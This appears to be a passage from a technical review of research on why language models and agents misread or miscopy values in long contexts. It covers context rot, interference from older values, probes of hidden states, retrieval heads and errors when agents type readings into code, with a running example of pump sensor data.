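On MMLU, the kind of filler made little difference, which suggests that length alone caused most of the fall. But on the variable sums, which are closer to what an agent does with sensor readings, essays did far more harm than whitespace, and keeping the facts next to the question prevented more than half of the harm from whitespace. Du and colleagues relate the effect of length to a bias, acquired in training, towards certain positions in the text.

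These results are only indirect evidence about carry-forward errors. On MMLU, Llama copied the facts as well as ever but then answered badly, which is nearly the reverse of a carry-forward error. The test of reciting the 50 variables is more relevant. Llama recited every list perfectly without filler, but only 83% of them with 30,000 tokens of essays, although some of these failures may have been harmless formatting differences. Mistral-7B, the other open model in the study, lost only one point on the same test.

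An example from Du and colleagues comes closer still. The problem states that x1 = 100, x2 = x1 and x3 = x2 + 46, and asks for x3. With 25,000 spaces inserted before the question, the model wrote that x2 equals 100. Three steps later it wrote that it did not have the value of x2, and concluded that it couldn't work out x3. The model failed to carry the correct value forward, though it didn't replace it with a wrong one.

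The effect of length varied widely between models. With 30,000 tokens of whitespace, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 still got every variable sum right. On school mathematics problems, GPT-4o lost 7.0 points, while Gemini gained 6.2. The figures for Claude are unreliable because the rows for two tasks are identical. Du and colleagues didn't run the recitation test on these commercial models, which sometimes refused to recite long inputs, so the finding that accuracy falls despite perfect recitation comes only from the two small open models. Nearly all the models date from 2024, and 30,000 tokens is short for current agents.

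### Context rot and plain copying

Context rot is a common name for a model's loss of reliability as its context grows while the task stays the same. Chroma's *Context Rot* (2025) reports tests of 18 models. Chroma makes a database that developers use to select relevant text for models, so it has a commercial interest in showing that long contexts work badly, but it published its code.

In one of its experiments, the model has to copy a text that repeats a single word, with one different word somewhere in it, such as "apples" in a long run of "apple". The texts were between 25 and 10,000 words long, and Chroma scored each copy by the number of edits needed to turn it into the original. All the models did worse as the texts got longer. Some put the odd word in the wrong place or repeated the common word until they reached their output limit, and several produced words that weren't in the original.

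This is better evidence that length harms copying, but repetitive text is unusually hard to copy, as Guo and colleagues found with repeated letters. Chroma also turned reasoning off or set it to the minimum for this test. The output grew with the input, so the experiment can't separate the effect of reading a long text from the effect of writing one.

In another experiment, models answered 306 questions about long chat histories. Every model did better with only the relevant parts (about 300 tokens on average) than with the full history (about 113,000 tokens). Reasoning improved the results but didn't close the gap. When given the full history, the Claude models often responded that they couldn't find the answer. Context rot therefore doesn't always lead to a wrong value, and two models that lose the same accuracy may misstate different numbers of values.

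Chroma also added distractors, sentences that resemble the answer but are wrong. If the question was about the best writing advice from a college classmate, a distractor might give the best advice from a college professor. One distractor lowered accuracy, four lowered it further, and the effect was stronger in longer texts.

### Similar values

An agent that checks pump P-14 every half-hour will soon have dozens of its flow rates in context, only one of which was taken at 09:40. Psychologists call it "proactive interference" when earlier information makes later information harder to recall. In *Unable to Forget*, Wang and Sun (2025) tested language models for the same effect. They gave each model a stream of updates to 46 keys, such as "visual art" and "landform", with the updates to different keys mixed together, then asked for the latest value of each key.

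Accuracy fell roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the number of updates per key, so going from 10 updates to 20 lowered it about as much as going from 100 to 200. Telling the models to ignore earlier values hardly helped. More updates also make the input longer, so Wang and Sun ran another version that kept the input length fixed and varied only the number of keys the model had to report. Llama 4 Maverick was almost always right when it had to report two keys, but less than 5% of the time when it had to report all 46. Input length can't explain this difference, although reporting more keys does require a longer answer.

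Chattaraj and Raj (2026), in *LLMs Remember First, Forget Last*, gave 39 models a similar test and asked for both the first and latest value of each key. When each key had 300 values, average accuracy was 25% for the first value and 3% for the latest. Every model did better on first values than on latest values across the whole test. Chattaraj and Raj suggest that early tokens have more influence because every later token can draw on them, but they didn't look inside the models to check this.

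They also sorted 9,753 wrong answers about latest values. The model gave an older value of the same key in 56.1% of them, no value in 42.5%, a different key's value in 0.7%, and a value that was nowhere in the input in 0.2%. Wang and Sun, by contrast, found that invented values became increasingly common when there were very many updates, so it is unclear how models fail in those cases.

If agents make the same kinds of mistake, most misstated readings will be real readings of the same pump from another time. But these tests probably underestimate confusion between keys, because a landform is never a plausible answer to a question about visual art, while P-15's flow rate is a plausible answer to a question about P-14's. Confusion over time also doesn't seem to explain the M006 case. In one way, though, the tests are harder than an agent's work, because only the order of the updates shows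 which value is the latest, while sensor readings usually have timestamps.

Some models resist this interference well. Chattaraj and Raj combine accuracy at all levels of interference into a score with a maximum of about 188. GPT-5 scored 186 for first values and 99 for latest values, while Claude Opus 4.5 scored 178 and 170. But Claude Opus 4.5 lost more accuracy in *LOCA-bench* than any other model, so confusion between old and new values of the same key is probably not the main reason.

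It is less clear whether larger models resist interference better. Wang and Sun found that they do, but Chattaraj and Raj found no significant relationship with model size for latest values. Chattaraj and Raj's result is weak evidence because they had to estimate the sizes of many commercial models. For example, they list GPT-5-nano as the same size as GPT-5.

### Dense tool output

Two contexts of the same length can also differ in how much text the model has to search for an answer. Fang, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied this in *AgentLongBench* with a guessing game in which an agent tries to identify a hidden item, such as a Pokémon character, from its attributes. After each guess, the game shows which attributes match, and the agent can use search tools to list possible items. A program generated long records of these games, and models answered questions about the records.

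The records came in two formats. In the concise format, a tool returned only the items that matched all the attributes in a query, so a record of a given length contained hundreds of turns. In the verbose format, it returned a full list for every attribute, so a record of the same length contained fewer but much longer turns. For each question, Fang and colleagues calculated how many tokens a model has to go through to find and combine the evidence. The table gives GPT-4.1's results on 128,000-token records.

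| Format | What the question was about | Tokens to search | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verbose | Game feedback | 536 | 68.2% |
| Concise | Game feedback | 2,044 | 47.3% |
| Concise | Tool output | 3,041 | 36.0% |
| Verbose | Tool output | 11,440 | 25.3% |

Accuracy falls steadily as the number of tokens to search rises, although the total length is the same in every row. Part of this pattern may arise because questions about tool output, such as finding duplicates, differ from questions about feedback. Comparing the two formats on the same kind of question avoids this problem. The verbose format was almost 11 points harder for questions about tool output but about 21 points easier for questions about feedback, probably because the model could skip a few large blocks of irrelevant text more easily than it could keep track of hundreds of turns.

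For agents, this suggests that a database result with thousands of similar rows is riskier than its length alone would imply, if the answer is among them. However, the evidence comes from one model, and Fang and colleagues measured whether answers were right, not whether the wrong ones misquoted values.

### The model's own earlier mistakes

A long run gives a model more chances to make mistakes, and those mistakes stay in its context. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) tested whether these earlier mistakes make new ones more likely. They gave models a list of common five-letter words, each paired with a whole number between −99 and 99. In each turn the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The task needs no planning, but the model has to carry the total correctly from one turn to the next.

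If a model gets each step right with a constant probability p and never corrects itself, the number of steps that it can complete with an overall success rate of s is

H = ln(s) / ln(p)

At 99% accuracy per step, a model would have an even chance of completing about 69 steps without a mistake. At 99.9%, it would have an even chance of completing about 693. In tests by Sinha and colleagues, Qwen3-32B was almost perfect on the first step, but its chance of a flawless run fell below 50% within 15 turns as its accuracy on individual turns declined. They counted a turn as correct if the model added the right number to its previous total, even if that total was already wrong, so a single early mistake couldn't by itself cause the decline.

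Sinha and colleagues separated the effect of length from that of earlier mistakes by replacing the model's previous answers with artificial ones containing a chosen share of errors. Even when all the previous answers were correct, models were less accurate at turn 100 than at the start, which is an effect of length. Models also became less accurate as the share of errors in the history increased, an effect the researchers call "self-conditioning". This is probably because language models learn to continue a text in the way it has been going, and a text full of mistakes is likely to continue with more of them.

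Larger models handled length better. Those with more than 200 billion parameters were nearly perfect at turn 100 if the history was free of errors. But larger models were still subject to self-conditioning, and asking models to check their own answers didn't fully solve the problem. If an agent writes 37.28 for P-14, the model may copy that wrong figure later, and the error could also make it more likely to misstate readings from other pumps.

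Models trained to reason before answering did not show this effect. The accuracy of Qwen3's thinking models at turn 100 stayed the same even when every earlier answer was wrong. If this also holds for agents, self-conditioning explains little of the fall in *LOCA-bench*, where DeepSeek-V3.2 and Kimi K2 both ran in thinking mode and still lost 72 points between the smallest and largest environments. But it may not hold for agents, because the thinking models' context in the experiment included their earlier answers without the reasoning behind them, and the models didn't refer back to those answers on new turns. An agent often has to use its earlier results, and many harnesses keep its old reasoning in the context, including any wrong values.

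## When the right value is inside the model but not in its output

Experiments on long contexts compare a model's input with its output, so when the output is wrong, they can't show whether the model had lost the right value or still had it and wrote something else. To find out, Karim, Sheaib and colleagues (2026) looked inside small open models in *Attention Deficits in Language Models*. They call a wrong answer a "procedural hallucination" when the right answer follows unambiguously from the prompt. The term covers both carry-forward errors and misreadings.

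The paper's opening example is close to a carry-forward error. A model counts the r's in "strawberry" by writing out letters and keeping a running count. It answers 3 when the working is short, but 6 when it is longer and 8 when it is longer still, even though the working contains no mistakes. The 6 is the count for everything the model had written, not for the word.

### Two tests of recall

The main experiments use simpler prompts with single-token answers. In the first task, the prompt assigns one word to KEY1, such as "apple", and another to KEY2, such as "banana", then asks for KEY1. In the second, the prompt assigns three words in turn to the same key, then asks for the first. A chosen number of filler tokens follows each assignment. The words come from a list of about 50 candidates, so a random guess is right about 2% of the time. In most of the experiments, the filler also contains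 the main wrong answer 12 times, to make the model more likely to give it.

A model can fail by writing something that isn't on the list, such as a punctuation mark, or by choosing the wrong word from it. Karim and colleagues call these Stage 2A and Stage 2B errors; plainer names are non-candidate and wrong-candidate errors. Two margins tell them apart. The model gives every token x a score z(x), called a logit, and the highest score wins. If C is the set of candidates and V the right one, then

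GateGap = max z(v) for v in C − max z(x) for x not in C

ValueGap = z(V) − max z(v) for v in C other than V

Suppose "apple" is the correct value and scores 9, "banana" scores 11, and the best token outside the candidate list scores 8. GateGap is 3, so the model answers with a candidate, but ValueGap is −2, so it answers "banana" instead of "apple".

The table gives results for 800 prompts per row.

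| Model | Task | Filler tokens | Accuracy | Errors that were wrong candidates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | Competing keys | 256 | 10.7% | 65.0% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | First value | 256 | 4.3% | 81.5% |
| Gemma-2-2B | First value | 256 | 80.1% | 98.7% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Competing keys | 2,048 | 38.5% | 98.2% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | First value | 2,048 | 0.1% | 53.9% |

Most errors were wrong candidates, but the kind of error depends heavily on the filler. When the filler was one token repeated 1,024 times, all of Qwen's errors in both tasks were non-candidates. Repetition alone also seems to lower accuracy. With 128 tokens of repeated filler, Qwen got 3.0% of the competing keys right, compared with 99.9% when equally long filler contained the planted wrong answers. The results therefore don't show how common each kind of error would be in ordinary text.

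Karim and colleagues often attribute wrong-candidate errors to a bias towards recent values. This seems to contradict Chattaraj and Raj's finding that models recalled first values better than latest ones. The planted wrong answers may explain the difference, since they all come after the first value. The number of values may also matter, because when each key in Chattaraj and Raj's test had only three values, models that got the first value wrong also tended to give a later one.

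### What a probe finds

A transformer processes text in a stack of layers. For each token it computes a list of numbers called the hidden state. Every layer modifies the hidden state, and its final version determines the logits. Karim and colleagues used half of the prompts to train a linear probe, a simple classifier that predicts the right word from the hidden state at the point where the model has to answer. They tested the probe on the other half, focusing on cases where the model had chosen the wrong candidate.

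When Qwen2.5-3B wrote a wrong value, the right one was often still in its hidden state, but less often as the filler grew. With competing keys, the probe found the right word in 74% of these cases with 256 filler tokens and 39% with 512. On the first-value task, the rates were 35% and 12%.

A probe on a middle layer found the right value in only 8% of cases in the easiest of these settings. This suggests that the right value reaches the answering position late and competes there with the wrong one, rather than being present from the start and then disappearing.

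In the 256-token experiment, the probe was more accurate than the model across all prompts, not just on those where the model chose the wrong candidate. Comparing them only on those errors would favour the probe, because the model's score there is zero by definition and a probe that merely made different mistakes would look good. About 51% of all prompts led to a wrong-candidate error. The probe got 74% of those right, so even if it failed on every other prompt, it would score about 38% overall, compared with 25.5% for the model's highest-scoring candidate.

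*Insights into LLM Long-Context Failures* (2024) had already reported that hidden states can encode where the relevant information is even when the model answers wrongly, a pattern it calls "know but don't tell". The pattern isn't universal. In *Do Hidden States Know More Than the Model Says?*, Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026) used a similar readout on 12 models. On three multiple-choice tests of knowledge, the readout did worse for every model than the best way of scoring the model's own answers, but on a fourth, TruthfulQA, it did better for 11 of the 12. The questions in these tests depend mostly on what models learned in training, though, whereas an agent's readings are in its context, as the right words are in Karim and colleagues' prompts.

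### Available and used information

Karim and colleagues express the gap between hidden state and answer with mutual information, written I(A; B), which measures how much knowing B reduces uncertainty about A. With V for the right value, H for the hidden state and Y for the model's best candidate:

I_avail = I(V; H), I_used = I(V; Y), η = I_used / I_avail

The model computes Y from H, so Y can't contain more information about V than H does, and the ratio η lies between 0 and 1. A low η means the hidden state contains the value, but little of that information reaches the answer.

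A result known as Fano's inequality gives a minimum for the used information. If M candidates are equally likely and the model's error rate is ε, then

I_used ≥ ln M − h(ε) − ε ln(M − 1)

where h(ε) = −ε ln ε − (1 − ε) ln(1 − ε). Identifying one of 50 equally likely words takes ln 50 = 3.912 nats, a unit equal to about 1.44 bits. Qwen's 25.5% accuracy means an error rate of 0.745, so

I_used ≥ 3.912 − 0.568 − 2.899 = 0.445 nats

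or about 0.45. The same formula gives 2.32 nats for the probe's 74%, but this is only a rough comparison, as Karim and colleagues acknowledge, because the probe's figure covers only cases where the model was wrong.

Another difficulty is that the formula gives only a minimum for the information the model used, so it can't show that the model used little. A model that always named the word after the right one on the list would be wrong every time, but anyone who spotted the pattern could work out the right word from its answers. The probe's success on the model's errors is better evidence than the ratio.

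Karim and colleagues also show that information declines geometrically when it passes through a chain of steps that each lose a fixed fraction of it. If each token kept 99.9% of the information, about 36% would be left after 1,024 tokens. But a transformer can attend directly to the token where the value first appeared, so the value doesn't have to pass through every token in between. The formula therefore describes one way distance could do harm, but doesn't show that the harm happens this way.

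### The cost of overcoming a bias

A model that leans towards the wrong answer needs stronger evidence to get the right one. To measure the bias, Karim and colleagues replace the word assigned to the key with "[REDACTED]", keep the rest of the prompt, and check how often the model still gives the right answer. If that probability is q, then reaching accuracy p takes at least

p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q))

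nats of information. In their example, q is 0.05 and p is 0.9:

0.9 ln(0.9/0.05) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.95) = 2.601 − 0.225 ≈ 2.38 nats, or 3.4 bits

Karim and colleagues miscalculated the figures they print, 2.25 nats and 3.2 bits. If the model would be right half the time without the evidence, 90% accuracy would take only 0.37 nats.

They use the same idea to check written reasoning. The model has to cite a passage for each step, and a second model judges the step with and without that passage. If the passage changes the judgment too little, the check flags the reasoning. In a test of Mistral-7B with 2,048 filler tokens, 99.5% of the answers that passed were right, compared with 63.7% of those flagged.

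### Which layers favour the wrong value

Each layer of a transformer has two main parts. Attention brings in information from earlier tokens, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP) then processes each token's hidden state separately. To find out which parts matter, Karim and colleagues used activation patching. They ran the model on pairs of prompts with the same keys and words in the same positions. One had random filler, and the model got it right (the clean run). The other had filler with planted wrong answers, and the model got it wrong (the corrupt run). They then repeated the corrupt run, but replaced the output of one part with its output from the clean run. If m is the right word's logit minus its competitor's, the effect is

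restoration = (m_patched − m_corrupt) / (m_clean − m_corrupt)

A value of 1 means the patch restored the right word's whole lead, and a negative value means it made things worse. The best single attention layer restored 0.18 of the lead in Qwen, 0.23 in Llama and 0.36 in Gemma. The worst late MLPs gave −0.20, −0.10 and −0.19, respectively. Karim and colleagues conclude that late attention layers restore the right value and late MLPs corrupt it.

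The evidence about attention is fairly consistent, but the evidence about MLPs is weaker. Patching most late MLPs had little effect, and patching the last one in Llama helped slightly. If an MLP caused the failure in the corrupt run, replacing its output with the one from the clean run should help. But with some of them it hurt, which means that those MLPs suppressed the right word more when the model got the answer right.

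*LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (2026) suggests a possible explanation. It reports that MLPs routinely reverse part of what the preceding attention and MLP have added. In the clean run, attention may greatly increase the right word's lead, and the MLP may then undo part of that increase. If so, moving only the MLP's output into the corrupt run would lower the right word's lead, even if the MLP did not contribute to the original mistake.

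Other work gives mixed support for the idea that MLPs cause these errors. *Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs* (2026) describes an MLP that overwrites a correct count already in the model. In one set of prompts where the right answer was 10, removing an MLP changed some wrong answers from 8 to 16 but never produced 10. *Localization Does Not Imply Steerability* (2026) found that MLPs pushed models towards wrong plus and minus signs in mathematics, and that no single attention head was responsible. But *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) used patching to test whether late MLPs suppressed correct answers about preferences over time, and the results contradicted that hypothesis. The role of MLPs seems to depend on the task, and finding a layer involved in an error doesn't necessarily show how to fix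 it.

### Restating the value

If distance causes the errors, a more recent copy of the value should prevent them. Karim and colleagues tested this with "checkpointing", which restates the correct binding every 128 tokens in the filler before the question. With competing keys and 1,024 filler tokens, checkpointing raised Qwen2.5-3B's correct answers from 0 to 399 out of 400. On the first-value task, it raised accuracy from 0% to 76.3%.

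These accuracies are almost the same as the 99.9% and 73.4% that Qwen had with only 128 filler tokens and no restatement. Checkpointing thus seems to work by turning a long-distance task into a short-distance one. It doesn't make the model better at the short-distance task.

Checkpointing failed for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on the first-value task with 2,048 filler tokens, where it raised the number of correct answers only from 0 to 1 out of 400. Karim and colleagues explain that the model had stopped answering with candidates, so giving it the value again couldn't help. But the average ValueGap was still −1.35 with checkpointing, which means that the right word also tended to score lower than another candidate.

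The researchers supplied the correct value themselves in these experiments, but an agent that restates its own readings could get them wrong. Karim and colleagues also designed versions with irrelevant or false restatements to test whether the content or just the format makes the difference, but report no results for them.

### Larger models and longer values

Most of these models have two or three billion parameters, far fewer than the models that run most agents. When Karim and colleagues tried a more natural task, based on notes, with two models of eight and nine billion parameters, the effect of distance largely disappeared. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct got 43.5% right with no filler and 43.0% with 2,048 tokens of filler, while Gemma-2-9b-it improved from 33% to 82%, mainly because it declined to answer less often. Restating the value still helped at the longest distance, raising Llama to 60%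 and Gemma to 100%. These results are stronger evidence that a nearby copy helps than that distance causes the errors.

Single-token answers are another limitation, because a reading such as 37.82 takes several tokens. Whitecross and Rahimi (2026), in *RecaLLM*, tested longer values by giving models a dictionary of numbered keys, each with a random ten-character string. The prompt either named the key or gave a mathematics problem that the model had to solve to find it. In contexts of 4,000 to 32,000 tokens, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct gave the right string 80.6% of the time when the prompt named the key and 27.1% when the model had to solve the problem.

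To check whether the model had lost track of the key, the researchers took runs in which it had solved the problem, stopped each one as it began to look up the value, and inserted the correct key and the exact text that comes before the value in the dictionary. The model only had to copy what came next, but Llama succeeded only 40.7% of the time. In one case, Qwen3-8B, in its reasoning mode, correctly found that the key was 2880 but wrote "aNdVypRo8F" instead of "oWI076j0H4". It repeated the same wrong string after the researchers inserted the key.

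This is closer to what an agent does when it stops to reason and then returns to a reading, although the experiment had no tools. The models had also never stated the value before, so these errors count as misreadings under the stricter definition. Whitecross and Rahimi suspect that related text in the model's reasoning interferes with copying. The extra length is probably not the whole explanation, because Llama's reasoning added only about 1,300 tokens on average.

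### Attention heads that copy

Each attention layer has many heads, and each head weights earlier tokens separately. *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) identified a small group of heads that copy requested information from the context. The researchers hid a sentence in a long text and asked the model a question about it. They counted a head as copying whenever the token it attended to most was in the hidden sentence and was also the token the model wrote next. Only about 3% to 6% of heads did this for at least a tenth of the sentence's tokens. When the researchers disabled the 50 strongest of these heads, every model they tested failed to retrieve most of the hidden information. Disabling random heads had much less effect.

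These retrieval heads differ from induction heads, which continue repeated text by matching the last few tokens. *Does RoPE Prevent or Degrade Retrieval Heads?* (2026) explains that a retrieval head finds something far back in the context because it is needed to answer a question. An agent probably needs both, with retrieval heads finding P-14's reading and induction heads then copying it digit by digit.

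Wu and colleagues found that attention patterns differed by type of retrieval error. When the model gave information from the wrong part of the text, its retrieval heads were active but focused on the wrong place. When it invented something, the heads mostly attended to the first token of the input, which often receives attention that isn't needed elsewhere. When it gave only part of the answer, the heads had missed the rest. With an open model, researchers could use these patterns to tell whether a wrong value like the 2.46 for M006 came from the wrong part of the text or was invented.

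The heads that copy can also change from one token to the next. Lin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval Heads are Dynamic*, found that Llama-3.1-8B used about 13 of its 1,024 heads for copying at a time, but 238 different ones across its answers. Of the heads used for either of two consecutive tokens, only about 28% were used for both. Disabling the heads that were copying at each step did more damage than disabling the ones that copy most often overall, although this is partly to be expected because the researchers selected those heads for what they were doing at that moment. If copying 37.82 relies on somewhat different heads for "37" and "82", the model could get one part wrong and the other right.

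Some values may also be harder to copy than others. *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (2025) found that attention heads that copy exact tokens matter for verbatim copying, while heads that copy whole concepts matter for tasks that depend on meaning. The word "apple" could presumably be copied either way, but the digits of a sensor reading have little meaning to preserve, so they probably depend on exact copying.

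Newer models also use retrieval heads while they reason. *Targeted Retrieval, Compact Representations* (2026) studied models that count items in a long text by listing them one at a time. Disabling selected retrieval heads raised the rate at which models failed to find the next item by 60 percentage points for Qwen and 80 for Gemma. Disabling random heads from the same layers raised it by only 10 points for Qwen and 7 for Gemma.

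### How models link values to names

A value copied correctly is still the wrong answer if it belongs to a different pump. *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?* (2023) proposed that a model marks a name and its value with the same internal label, a "binding ID", and uses the label to find the value later. *Representational Analysis of Binding in Language Models* (2024) found that part of the binding information is the order in which things appear. By this account, a model asked about the second box in a list looks for the second item.

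Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, showed that order isn't enough for longer lists. They studied prompts such as "Pete loves jam, Ann loves pie", followed by a question about who loves what. In nine models with between 2 and 72 billion parameters, they found three ways of retrieving the answer:

- The positional mechanism finds the answer by its place in the list.
- The lexical mechanism finds the entry that contains the name in the question.
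- The reflexive mechanism points directly at the answer itself, and is useful when the answer comes before the name in the entry.

To separate the mechanisms, the researchers inserted hidden states from one prompt into a run on another, choosing the prompts so that each mechanism would give a different answer. In lists of 20 entries, position determined the answer near the beginning and end. In the middle, it accounted for only about 20% of Gemma-2-2B's behaviour, and many other answers came from entries near the one expected from position. *Bucketing the Good Apples* (2026) also found that position explained this model's answers well at the edges of a list and badly in the middle.

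Gur-Arieh and colleagues combined the mechanisms in a formula for the score of each entry i:

Yᵢ = w_pos · N(i | i_P, σ²) + w_lex · 1{i = i_L} + w_ref · 1{i = i_R}

Here i_P, i_L and i_R are the entries that the positional, lexical and reflexive mechanisms point to, and the w's are weights learned from data. The positional term is a bell curve N centered on i_P, and its width σ is greatest for entries in the middle. The other two terms each add to the score of a single entry. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, the formula's predictions scored 0.95 against Gemma-2-2B's probabilities. Predictions from position alone scored 0.44, lower than the 0.50 for treating every entry as equally likely.

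In a table of pumps, a model can therefore find P-14's flow by its row or by its label. If the label is a weak cue, perhaps because P-13 and P-15 look so similar, the model may copy a reading from a nearby row. This became more likely in Gemma-2-2B when 10,000 tokens of filler separated the entries. The lexical mechanism weakened, and position gave almost no information about the first half of the list, apart from the first entry. But the lists contained distinct words, not rows of similar numbers, so it is unknown how often models make this mistake with sensor data.

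Repeated readings raise a further problem, because a model may not keep a running record of the current value. *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (2026) tested models on boxes whose contents change, and found that the models tend to work out what a box contains when asked instead of keeping track as they read. If the same is true of agents, a model given ten readings for P-14 has no stored "current flow" to look up. It has to pick the right reading out of all ten each time, which may be why older values interfere so much with newer ones.

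### Looking inside agents

None of these experiments examined a carry-forward error in an agent, and the closest work probes agents for other things. *Memory Control Signals Emerge Before Action in Long Horizon Agents* (2026) looks at whether an agent's hidden state shows that it is about to need its memory, and notes that a successful probe doesn't by itself reveal how the model works. *Do Benign-Trained Hidden-State Probes Detect Tool Errors Under Adversarial Conditions?* (2026) trained probes on agents' normal tool use and tested whether they could detect mistakes when someone tried to manipulate the agent. Across three models, the probes didn't consistently beat simpler measures of uncertainty, such as the probabilities the model gave to the tokens of its tool calls. With one model and one kind of attack, all the simpler measures did better than the probes.

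Researchers could test this directly by collecting runs in which an agent first states a reading correctly and later gets it wrong, then probing the hidden state just before the first wrong token. If the probe recovered the right digits, the model had the value but failed to use it. Researchers could do this with open models from *LOCA-bench*, such as DeepSeek-V3.2, but only Anthropic could do it with Claude Opus 4.5.

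## Copying values into code

The agent in the M006 run made its mistake while typing readings into a Python program. Agents often write programs like this because ordinary software is better than a language model at arithmetic and comparisons. But unless the program fetches the data itself, the model has to type it in, and the program calculates with whatever numbers the model typed.

### Why nothing stops a wrong constant

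Suppose, as an illustration, that an agent has to flag every machine whose vibration is above 2.0. The database gives 1.61 for M006, but the model types 2.46. (The other two machines and their readings are invented.)

```python
readings = {"M005": 1.12, "M006": 2.46, "M007": 0.87}
flagged = [m for m, v in readings.items() if v > 2.0]
print(flagged)
```

The program runs without an error and prints M006. With the right reading it would have printed an empty list.

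Python catches many other mistakes. If the model misspells a variable or asks for a column that doesn't exist, the program normally fails, and the harness returns the error message to the model. But 2.46 and 1.61 are both valid numbers, so Python raises no error when one replaces the other. Testing the program's logic wouldn't reveal the mistake either, because the program correctly finds that 2.46 is above 2.0.

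The calculation also makes the error harder to notice. If the program printed the average of the three readings, it would print 1.48 instead of 1.20. An average doesn't have to match any of the readings, so a user who didn't find 1.48 in the database would have no reason to be suspicious. The wrong constant appears only in the code, which the user may never see.

The program's output then enters the context as a tool result. Someone who checks the agent's report against its tool results will find M006 flagged in that output, and has to go back to the original database query to see that the flag is wrong.

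Checking gets harder as the number of constants grows. In *Verbatim Data Transcription Failures in LLM Code Generation*, Haque, Gupta and colleagues (2026) give calibration tables, cryptographic constants and lists of permitted users as examples of data that developers put directly into code. They point out that reviewers tend to look at a program's logic and may not try to check hundreds of numbers.

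### A test with long decimals

Haque and colleagues asked 11 open-weight models to copy 100, 300 or 500 numbers into Python code. The numbers had 28 digits each, such as 56745205.12641613782888039275. One version of the prompt asked for a separate variable for each number. The other asked for code that added the numbers up, and banned lists so that the model still had to write a separate constant for each one. Every model did 100 runs with each prompt at each length, for 6,600 runs in all. A run was perfect if every number appeared in the code as the same string of characters.

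Of the 2,200 runs with 100 numbers, 909 were perfect, but none of the 4,400 runs with 300 or 500 numbers were. The table shows the average percentage of numbers that five of the models copied, and how often they copied none of the 500.

| Model | 100 numbers | 300 numbers | 500 numbers | Runs with none of the 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 100.0 | 73.9 | 35.9 | 2.0 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 99.9 | 52.9 | 25.9 | 6.5 |
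| Llama 3.2 3B | 99.7 | 11.3 | 1.0 | 83.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 70B | 97.4 | 3.7 | 0.5 | 80.0 |
| Mistral Large 123B | 36.4 | 13.4 | 4.8 | 45.0 |

Larger models weren't always better at copying. Llama 3.2, with three billion parameters, copied all 100 numbers in 94.5% of its runs, while Mistral Large, with 123 billion, never did.

The models used no tools and hadn't stated the numbers before, so a miscopied number in this test would count as a misreading under the stricter definition. But the test isolates the step where the M006 run went wrong, in which a model has to copy a number from its context into a program.

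### The chance of a perfect copy

If a model copies each number correctly with probability q, and its errors are independent, the chance that a list of N numbers is perfect is

P(perfect) = q^N

With q = 0.999, this is 90% for 100 numbers, 74% for 300 and 61% for 500.

Neither model in the test produced a perfect copy of a 300-number or 500-number list, although this formula predicts that most copies would be perfect. gpt-oss-120b copied all 100 numbers correctly in each of its 200 runs, or 20,000 numbers without an error. If q were below about 0.99985, the chance of this happening would be less than 5%. With q at that level, about 96% of the 300-number lists and 93% of the 500-number lists should have been perfect. For Llama 3.2, the formula predicts 0.945³, or 84%, at 300 numbers and 0.945⁵, or 75%, at 500.

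Haque and colleagues conclude that q itself falls as the list gets longer. An ordinary program that copies a list keeps a counter, but a language model has to work out from the text so far which numbers it has already written and which comes next. As the output grows, the model has to find its place among more similar-looking numbers, and becomes more likely to skip some, repeat some or stop following the format. This explanation is plausible, but the experiment didn't test it.

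There is related evidence from stronger models. Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, gave Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek R1 eight kinds of repetitive task, such as reversing a list or adding long numbers. Over about 200,000 prompts, a constant error rate with independent errors didn't fit the results well. They propose instead that small inaccuracies in attention are correlated and add up over the length of the task, until the total crosses a threshold and the model produces a wrong token. If there are two plausible directions in which the model can go wrong, their formula simplifies to

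P(perfect) = 1 − e^(−1/(rc²))

where c is the length of the task and r is a noise rate that depends on the model and the prompt. Suppose r is such that the model gets 99% of 100-item lists right. It would then get 40% of 300-item lists and 17% of 500-item lists right, whereas independent errors would give 97% and 95%. The general formula fitted most of the tasks closely, although it failed completely on one. *A Quantitative Study of Sustained Focus in Large Language Models* (2025) also describes sudden falls in accuracy on repetitive tasks, typically somewhere between 10 and 300 items, when the context window still had plenty of room.

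Accumulated errors could therefore explain a steep fall in perfect copies between 100 and 300 numbers. But in this example they would still leave many perfect copies at 300, so something else probably contributed to there being none.

### Altered, missing or cut off

The output may have hit a length limit. gpt-oss-120b's best run with 300 numbers contained 269 of them, and its best run with 500 contained 271. For gpt-oss-20b, the figures were 265 and 259. If the models had only made scattered errors, their best runs on the longer list should have contained many more correct numbers. The similar totals suggest that the output stopped at about the same point each time, either because the software cut it off or because the model tends to stop there. Haque and colleagues consider this likely but couldn't confirm it, because they didn't analyse the raw outputs. They also don't report any limits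 on input or output length, which could matter because 500 such numbers take at least 5,500 tokens in a model that splits digits into groups of three, even without variable names.

A fixed limit can't be the whole explanation. A limit alone would have left the count unchanged, but gpt-oss-120b copied about 222 numbers on average from the list of 300 and 179 from the list of 500. About 45% of all runs with 300 numbers and 56.5% of those with 500 contained none of the expected numbers. gpt-oss-20b copied 214 of 300 numbers in its median run, but none in a quarter of its runs. Occasional slips wouldn't produce this pattern. The model may have refused the task, written placeholders or changed the format of every number.

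The scoring can't distinguish these cases, because it only checks whether each exact string appears somewhere in the output. It treats a number with one wrong digit like a missing number. It also rejects harmless changes. One number in the sample prompt ends in a zero, and a model that left out the zero would fail the run even though the value is the same. But it would accept a number assigned to the wrong variable.

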